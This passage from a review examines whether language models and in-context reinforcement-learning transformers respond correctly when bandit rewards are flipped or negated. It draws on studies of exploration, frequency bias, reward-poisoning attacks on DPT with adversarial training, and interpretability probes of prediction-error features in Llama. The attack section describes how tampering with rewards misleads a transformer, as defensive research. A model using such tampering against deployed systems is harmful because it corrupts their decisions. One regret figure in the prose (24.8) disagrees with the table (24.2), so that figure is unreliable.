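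With meaningless names such as "f4tjo5", Qwen and Gemini scored 0.15 to 0.16, about the same as UCB. So these newer models can explore sensibly in an easy game. The game was much easier than the five-button task of Krishnamurthy and colleagues because the rewards had no noise and the prompt listed the averages.

The study also negates rewards, although its authors don't describe it that way. In a second set of games, the options paid −25, −50 and −75. When the names were misleading, "Highest" paid −75 and "Lowest" paid −25, so every option paid the negative of what it paid in the first game with true names. Austin and colleagues found that models explored substantially more when rewards were negative and were much less likely to follow the names. The models therefore seem more likely to leave a favoured option when rewards are negated than when they are swapped but all stay positive.

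This is the closest published result to a direct test of negation in a bandit, but it has two possible explanations. The models may have compared the options and found that "Lowest" lost the fewest points. Or a negative number may have prompted them to try something else, much as it would prompt a learner whose estimates start at zero. The researchers examined the second explanation by forcing the first choice, setting its reward between −2 and 2, and checking whether the model then switched options. A switch at that point shows that the model reacts to the sign, but not that it will settle on the best option.

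### Copying the most frequent action

A model can also fail to reverse when the record contains all the evidence it needs. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) tested frequency bias, the habit of repeating the most common action in the prompt regardless of the reward it earned. For a game with ten coloured buttons, they built records that began with 2 to 10 random presses and then repeated the last press up to 100 times. They measured the probability the model gave each button.

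The model's choices fell into three groups. A "greedy" choice was the button with the best reward in the record, a "frequent" choice was the most common button, and "other" covered the rest. A button that was both the best and the most common counted as greedy, so a frequent choice always means the model passed over a better button that it could see in the record.

Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google with 2 billion parameters, made the frequent choice 96% of the time, and its confidence in that choice increased with the number of repetitions. The 27-billion-parameter version made the frequent choice only 14% of the time and mostly chose greedily.

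Suppose blue fills 100 lines of a record and other buttons fill five. Flipping the scores does not change these counts, so the 2B model should keep choosing blue. The 27B model should switch if the record includes a button that now scores better. Frequency bias can therefore explain why a small model fails to reverse even on a fixed record, but it is a weak explanation for failures in larger models.

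The larger model's weakness was exploration. In games of 50 rounds with ten buttons, Gemma 2 27B tried an average of 6.5 buttons when it could reason in writing, and the 2B model tried four. Without written reasoning, all sizes tried about 2.5. The models tried few new buttons after the first ten rounds, and doubling the length of the game didn't help. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models showed the same pattern. If a different button, picked at random, became the best, Gemma 2 27B would never have tried it in about four games out of ten.

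Making the models try every button once at the start greatly improved their results. In the 2025 version of the paper, Schmied and colleagues add that the 27B model then performed almost as well as UCB. This is good evidence that the model can use rewards once it has them, and it supports using forced samples to test reversal.

### Correct reasoning followed by a greedy choice

A model can also calculate the right choice and then fail to make it. Schmied and colleagues asked Gemma 2 27B to write down the UCB algorithm, calculate its value for each button, and then choose accordingly. They judged the reasoning correct if it gave the right button the highest value, which happened in 87% of cases. The model still made the greedy choice in 64% of those cases, and chose the button that UCB recommends in only about a quarter.

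The researchers call this a "knowing-doing gap", but the finding is narrower than a general failure to act on calculated values. They define a greedy choice as the button with the highest UCB value among those the model has already tried. This differs from the recommended button only when some button is still untried, because UCB gives untried buttons an infinite value. So whenever the model chose greedily, it passed over an untried button. These choices don't show that the model would ignore a low score on a button it had pressed many times.

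"Knowing" is also a generous description. In the paper's printed example, the model correctly gives the untried buttons a value of infinity but then writes that green has the highest value, at about 1.47, so the mistake occurs in its reasoning, before it acts.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a clearer case in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*. They had gpt-oss-20b move through a small maze with a key and a locked door. In three examples, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. Three examples don't show how common this is, but they show that a model can have the right information and still act against it. If that happened with scores, a model could read a flipped record correctly and press blue anyway.

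### Does training fix these habits?

Schmied and colleagues trained the 2B and 9B models by reinforcement learning on bandit games, rewarding the reasoning and actions that earned more. Regret generally fell. The share of buttons the 2B model tried rose by 12 percentage points, and its share of frequent choices dropped from 96% to 67%.

The change is larger in records with at most ten repetitions, where frequent choices dropped from 70% to 35% and "other" choices rose from 8% to 35%. Greedy choices, the remainder, rose only from about 22% to 30%. The trained model had mostly learned to try something different, which helps in live play but would do little to make it follow the flipped scores on a fixed record.

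Training can also make exploration worse. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that after training on bandits, a model with 7 billion parameters had lower regret but permanently abandoned the best arm more often. A short game rewards early commitment because most runs happen to commit to a good option. After a reversal, the same habit would make the model less likely to detect the change.

### Which failures remain?

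These habits lead to different results in three tests. The table covers the case where blue was better before the change and the fixed records include both buttons.

| Habit | Live play with swapped odds | Fixed record, mostly blue, flipped | Fixed record, equal counts, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice without exploration | may get stuck on blue | green | green |
| Frequency bias | repeats its early choices | blue | no consistent choice |
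| Trouble working out averages | unreliable | unreliable | unreliable |
| Strong preference for blue's name | blue | blue | blue |

Poor exploration can explain failures when a model has to learn the rewards through its own choices, including some of the slow switching after the odds change. It can't explain why a model keeps the same choice when the rewards are reversed in a fixed record that covers every option, because the model doesn't need to explore. Frequency bias can explain that failure, mainly in small models, if one option appears much more often in the record than the others.

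Neither poor exploration nor repetition explains why flipping the scores of past programs had little effect. The prompt included all ten attempts with their scores, and no single attempt dominated it. A broader tendency to copy whatever the prompt contains could explain the result, but only if the scores have little influence on what the model copies.

Poor exploration is also a bad explanation for the banking task with swapped feedback, because the model didn't have to search for rewarded answers and its accuracy still rose.

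The last column of the table describes the cleanest remaining test. A tester could show ten presses of each button in alternating order, flip the scores, and ask the model only to maximise its reward. Half the records should end with blue and half with green, to rule out a habit of repeating the last line. A model that still favoured blue would be misreading the numbers, following the button's name, or giving the scores too little weight.

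## What do purpose-trained models and measurements inside models show?

The language models described so far learned mostly from general text, so it is hard to tell what in their training would make them use a reward. Researchers have also trained transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, specifically to learn from rewards in their context, and these models clearly use rewards. Others have looked inside language models for the quantities a reinforcement learner would compute, and found signals in Llama 3 70B that resemble prediction errors. But no study seems to have shown that negating the rewards reverses such a signal and, through it, the model's choice.

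### Imitating a learner or predicting the best action

Algorithm distillation trains a transformer to imitate another program while that program is still learning. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, ran ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms on many tasks and saved every observation, action and reward. They then trained a transformer to predict each action from the history before it, by minimising

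L(θ) = −Σ log P_θ(a_t | h_{t−1}, o_t)

Here a_t is the algorithm's next action, o_t is its current observation, and h_{t−1} contains its earlier observations, actions and rewards. After training, the transformer learns new tasks in context, from its own actions and rewards.

Rewards help with this prediction because they explain why the algorithm changes its behaviour. If a learner stops pressing the blue button after a run of zero rewards, a transformer that uses those rewards can predict the switch. When the researchers trained the transformer on expert play, which doesn't show a learner improving, it beat random guessing in a bandit but couldn't reliably learn new tasks.

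Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained the decision-pretrained transformer (DPT) to predict the best action in a given state from a set of interactions with the task, rather than to predict another learner's next action. The interactions can come from random behaviour, in which case the transformer can't find the best action by imitating them and has to work it out from the rewards.

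This difference matters for a flipped record because algorithm distillation could teach a transformer to copy the previous press late in the record. By that point a bandit algorithm has usually settled on one button, so predicting the same press as last time is nearly always correct. A flipped record would also be unlike the transformer's training data, since a competent learner would rarely keep pressing the button that gives less reward. When the training records contain random presses instead, the number of presses is unrelated to a button's quality, so a flipped record looks like an ordinary record from another game.

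Negating rewards is a problem even for DPT. In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026) trained it on five-armed bandits much like those in the original work. Each arm's mean reward lies between 0 and 1, and individual rewards vary around that mean with a standard deviation of 0.3. Replacing each reward r with 1 − r turns any such bandit into another that is equally likely to appear in training, but replacing r with −r gives mean rewards between −1 and 0, which never appear in training.

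In theory, a well-trained DPT behaves like Thompson sampling that starts with the training games as its prior belief. We can work out what such a learner would do with two buttons after ten presses of each:

| Record | Average for blue | Average for green | Probability of blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.999 |
| Flipped | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.001 |
| Negated | −0.7 | −0.3 | 0.32 |

The learner reverses its choices perfectly under the flip but only weakly under negation. Its prior rules out means below zero, so under negation it estimates that both buttons have a mean just above zero and hardly distinguishes them. A real transformer could do worse, because its training never determined how it should respond to negative rewards.

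Laskin and colleagues tested a transformer on a ten-armed bandit in which the reward was usually under odd-numbered arms during training and under even-numbered arms in the test. The transformer did nearly as well as UCB, so it hadn't merely learned to favour odd numbers. The test didn't reverse the rewards, though, because a high reward was still good.

### Training a model to resist false rewards

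Sasnauskas and colleagues trained DPT to keep choosing well when an attacker tampers with its rewards during use. In each round, with probability ε, the attacker replaces the true reward r with r + φ_a, where φ_a is an amount it chose for arm a. The attacker learns these amounts by trial and error to lower the model's true total reward, and is penalized if they are too large. In adversarial training, the model and 200 attackers, each in its own game, learn at the same time. The model sees the tampered rewards, but the correct answer in training is still the arm that is truly best.

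The table gives average regret over 500 rounds, measured with the true rewards, for ε = 0.4. Random choices would give a regret of about 167, and always choosing the worst arm would give about 333.

| Player | True rewards | Random tampering | Attacker trained against this player |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPT | 11.5 | 37.2 | 59.4 |
| DPT after adversarial training | 13.0 | 38.7 | 24.2 |
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 34.2 | 94.3 |
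| UCB | 16.0 | 38.1 | 88.1 |
| UCB variant built to resist tampering | 15.8 | 31.8 | 82.5 |

Adversarial training cut regret from 59.4 to 24.8 against the attackers trained to defeat the original DPT. It didn't help against random tampering, and it made the model slightly worse with true rewards. An attacker that adjusted to the player's earlier choices raised the adversarially trained model's regret to 88. Training against such attackers lowered it to 37 but raised regret with true rewards to 21.

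The researchers found a similar pattern in tasks with several steps. In a 5 × 5 grid with one goal worth 1 point per step and another worth 2, the original DPT averaged 307 points per episode with true rewards and 144 under attack. After adversarial training, it averaged 267 with true rewards and 242 under attack. Natural policy gradient averaged 229 under attack, but only after 100 episodes of practice in the same grid. In a three-dimensional world where the model had to find the right coloured box, an attack lowered the original DPT's score from 110 to 70 and the adversarially trained model's from 113 to 105.

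In one episode from the grid, an attacker added 1 to the reward at the better goal, so the model saw a reward of 3, which had never occurred in its original training. The model settled at a place with a low reward until another round of training corrected this, whereas a learner that pursues high numbers should have stayed at the better goal. So a transformer can learn to use familiar rewards without learning the general rule that a higher number is better. This is only one example, but it suggests that a model might fail under negation because the numbers are unfamiliar.

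Resisting corrupted rewards and following reversed ones are opposite goals. Suppose blue has a true mean of 0.8 and green 0.5, and an attacker subtracts 1.5 from blue's reward in 40% of rounds. Blue's average drops to 0.2, so a learner that relies on the average switches to green. But blue's rewards now fall into two clusters, around 0.8 and −0.7. A model that uses the fact that means lie between 0 and 1 can treat the low cluster as tampering and stay with blue, which is the right answer in Sasnauskas and colleagues' test.

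In a reversal test, the model is supposed to maximise the displayed reward, so staying with blue is a failure. A model that has learned to discount values around −0.7 would be especially likely to fail under negation, because negation produces those values. Regret under attack, whether low or high, therefore doesn't show whether a model would reverse. When a tester flips every reward, the model also loses the clues that let it resist an attack, because no true rewards are left to compare with the false ones.

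### Lower regret in trained language models

DPT and the distilled transformers are small networks that receive rewards as numbers, with no written instructions. *When Greedy Wins* applies similar ideas to two language models, the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. In the imitation version, the models learned from written examples of calculating UCB's value for every arm and picking the arm with the highest value. In the reinforcement learning versions, training rewarded the models for the points they won, for choosing arms with a high true mean, or for making the same choice as UCB.

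The table shows results for the 7B model in games with five arms and 300 rounds. The last column counts the games, out of 64, in which a player never chose the best arm again after round 50.

| Player | Rounds on the best arm | Games that abandoned it |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63% | 0 |
| Imitation of UCB's written calculations | 81% | 4 |
| Reinforcement learning, points won | 80% | 1 |
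| Reinforcement learning, true means | 81% | 2 |
| Reinforcement learning, agreement with UCB | 86% | 5 |
| UCB | 81% | 2 |
| Greedy algorithm | 72% | 16 |

The rise in abandoned arms that came with lower regret is plausible but rests on only a few games. Better evidence comes from the reasoning of the model that learned to agree with UCB. In 98% of its answers, it used a changed formula:

Q(a) + C √(ln(N(a) + 1) / N(a))

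This bonus depends only on how many times the arm has been pressed, while ordinary UCB's bonus also grows slowly when the player ignores an arm. With C = 0.5, an arm pressed only once keeps a bonus of 0.42 for the rest of the game, but under ordinary UCB its bonus rises from 0.99 in round 50 to 1.19 in round 300. The player may therefore never return to an arm that gave low rewards early on by chance.

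The paper's 15 test environments vary the number of arms, the noise, the type of reward or the average level, but none deliberately reverses the rewards. The games in the table do test negation indirectly. Each arm's mean comes from a bell curve centred on zero, so negating all the rewards gives another equally likely game. The model's expected performance must therefore be the same on the negated games as on the originals. Even before training, the model chose the best arm in 63% of rounds, compared with 20% by chance. Since negation turns the best arm into the worst, the model's choices must depend on the sign of the rewards, at least when it plays from round 1 and the prompt lists each arm's average. This is only weak evidence about how the model would choose when given a fixed record in which it has already pressed one arm many times.

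Training on a narrow range of rewards can impair this ability. A model trained to imitate UCB only in games with rewards of 0 or 1 made systematic arithmetic mistakes on negative rewards. In one environment, 78% of its choices contradicted the values it had calculated. This rose to 89% when the average reward was lowered by 1 and fell to 44% when it was raised by 1. The model trained on whether its choices agreed with UCB's in the same games did much better. The imitation model would probably fail if the rewards were negated, but it might reverse normally under a recorded-reward flip, which would keep the numbers between 0 and 1.

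### Prediction errors inside Llama

To see how a model arrives at its choices, researchers can look inside it for prediction errors, the gaps between actual and expected rewards. In tasks with several steps, the usual version is the temporal difference error:

δ = r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The prediction error is δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a), where Q(s, a) is the total reward the learner expects after taking action a in state s. The reward r arrives immediately, and the factor γ reduces the value of the best action in the new state s′ to account for the delay. A bandit has no later state, so δ = r − Q(a). If the learner expects 0.3 and receives 1, the error is 0.7. When the rewards are negated, it expects −0.3 and receives −1, so the error is −0.7. In longer tasks, negating the rewards only approximately negates the errors, because the largest negated value is the negative of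 the smallest original value.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) looked for this quantity in Llama 3 70B. In their main task, the model went left or right to reach an apple or an orange, then left or right again to earn points. It played 100 games of 30 episodes each, with random choices in the first seven episodes. The model often found the best route, while the 8-billion-parameter version did no better than chance. A standard learning algorithm based on the temporal difference error described Llama's choices better than a version that considered only immediate rewards. A rule that repeats past actions did worse than chance, so copying doesn't explain this behaviour.

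The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that describe a model's internal activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature about halfway through the model correlated at 0.58 with the algorithm's prediction error. It also jumped in a similar way when the researchers changed the rewards or the effects of the moves partway through a game.

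A correlation could arise by accident, so Demircan and colleagues also changed the feature while the model was playing. Setting it to zero lowered the model's score and made its choices less like the learning algorithm's. Forcing it to a strongly negative value weakened the traces of expected rewards and prediction errors later in the network. As a control, they switched off the feature least related to the prediction error, and the choices did not become less like the algorithm's. This is good evidence that the feature contributes to the choices, but the control is rather weak because the least related feature may have little effect on anything in this task.

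The result doesn't show that the feature tracks the sign of a reward, because the printed games award only zero or positive points. In these games, a feature that responds to large numbers could look much like one that responds to good outcomes. The feature could also respond to surprise. In a task without rewards, where Llama predicted the next word in a random walk through a network of words, the researchers found a similar feature for errors about which words would follow. Switching off that feature reduced the model's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%, where the highest possible accuracy was about 25%.

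### Swapping the signs in a grid

In an appendix task, Demircan and colleagues did swap the plus and minus signs of the rewards. Llama read the moves of a simple learning program in a 5 × 5 grid and predicted its next move. The program earned +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for every other step. Four features inside Llama correlated at 0.75 or higher with the program's prediction errors, and switching them off made Llama's predictions clearly worse.

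Llama also predicted the moves less well when the rewards were random or missing, so it made some use of the rewards. Swapping their signs seems to have had a smaller effect than removing them, though the researchers give only a plot and describe it unclearly. A smaller effect wouldn't be surprising, because the recorded moves stayed the same and the program still headed for the goal, which now carried a −1. A good observer could conclude that this program seeks −1 and predict its moves as well as before.

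The sign swap therefore tests how well Llama predicts someone else's actions, and to predict them correctly it has to keep the old choice. In a bandit where Llama had to maximise the reward itself, it would have to switch. The researchers report no sign swap for the apple-and-orange task, where Llama made its own decisions.

### A signal the model may not use

A network can also contain information that has little to do with its decisions. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) trained small transformers by the DPT method to find a hidden reward in grids and branching mazes. Given an exploratory walk as context, the transformer had to choose the best move from a given place. In the grids, a simple statistical readout of the network's activity could accurately recover the value of the current place, but it recovered the straight-line distance to the goal even better. That distance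 is not the same as the number of moves an agent needs. Fang and Rajan conclude that the network had learned a map and used the direction to the goal, and that the apparent value was mostly a by-product.

They also replaced every reward in the context with zero. In the grids, the network's internal map hardly changed. In the mazes, it changed more but kept its rough branching structure. Without rewards, the transformer almost always moved back towards the entrance, except at the entrance itself. Moving back is the best action in nearly all of the maze's 127 places, and only the six on the path from the entrance to the reward require a left or right turn. Removing the reward would therefore make little difference to a score that weighted every place equally, even though the transformer needs the reward to find the goal.

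Fang and Rajan didn't negate the reward, and it is hard to predict what would happen if they did. The reward in their tasks marks a location, so a transformer trained on such tasks might treat any unusual number as the goal and go straight to a location marked −1. Its choices would then depend on the reward but not on its sign.

### A measurement under negated rewards

An internal signal that correlates with reward could track at least three things: how surprising the number is, how it compares with the expected number, or whether the outcome is good for the stated goal. Researchers can distinguish these by using both negation and goal inversion. The table shows how each signal should respond to an unexpectedly large result from the blue button.

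| The signal tracks | Reward 1, highest total wins | Reward −1, highest total wins | Reward −1, lowest total wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | high | high | high |
| Error in the printed number | high | low | low |
| Error relative to the goal | high | low | high |

A tester could run the measurement on a model that plays the two-button game well:

1. Find a feature that follows prediction errors in ordinary records that contain both gains and losses, and then keep its definition fixed.
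2. Take new records with ten presses of each button and make a negated copy of each, leaving the presses and their order unchanged.
3. Compare the feature on matching lines. If it tracks signed errors, it should rise above its usual level in one copy where it falls below it in the other. Some features can't fall below zero, so separate features may represent gains and losses.
4. Run the original record again, but give the feature the values it had in the negated copy. Then do the opposite with the negated record.

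The last step tests whether the choice depends on the sign. Suppose the model presses blue with probability 0.8 on the original record and 0.2 on the negated one. If inserting the feature's values from the negated record while the model processes the original also brings the probability close to 0.2, most of the sign's effect on the choice passes through that feature. Changes of the same size to other active features should have much less effect. If the feature reverses but the model keeps pressing blue, the model represents the loss but doesn't use it to choose. If the model switches to green while the feature stays the same, another part of the network must cause the reversal.
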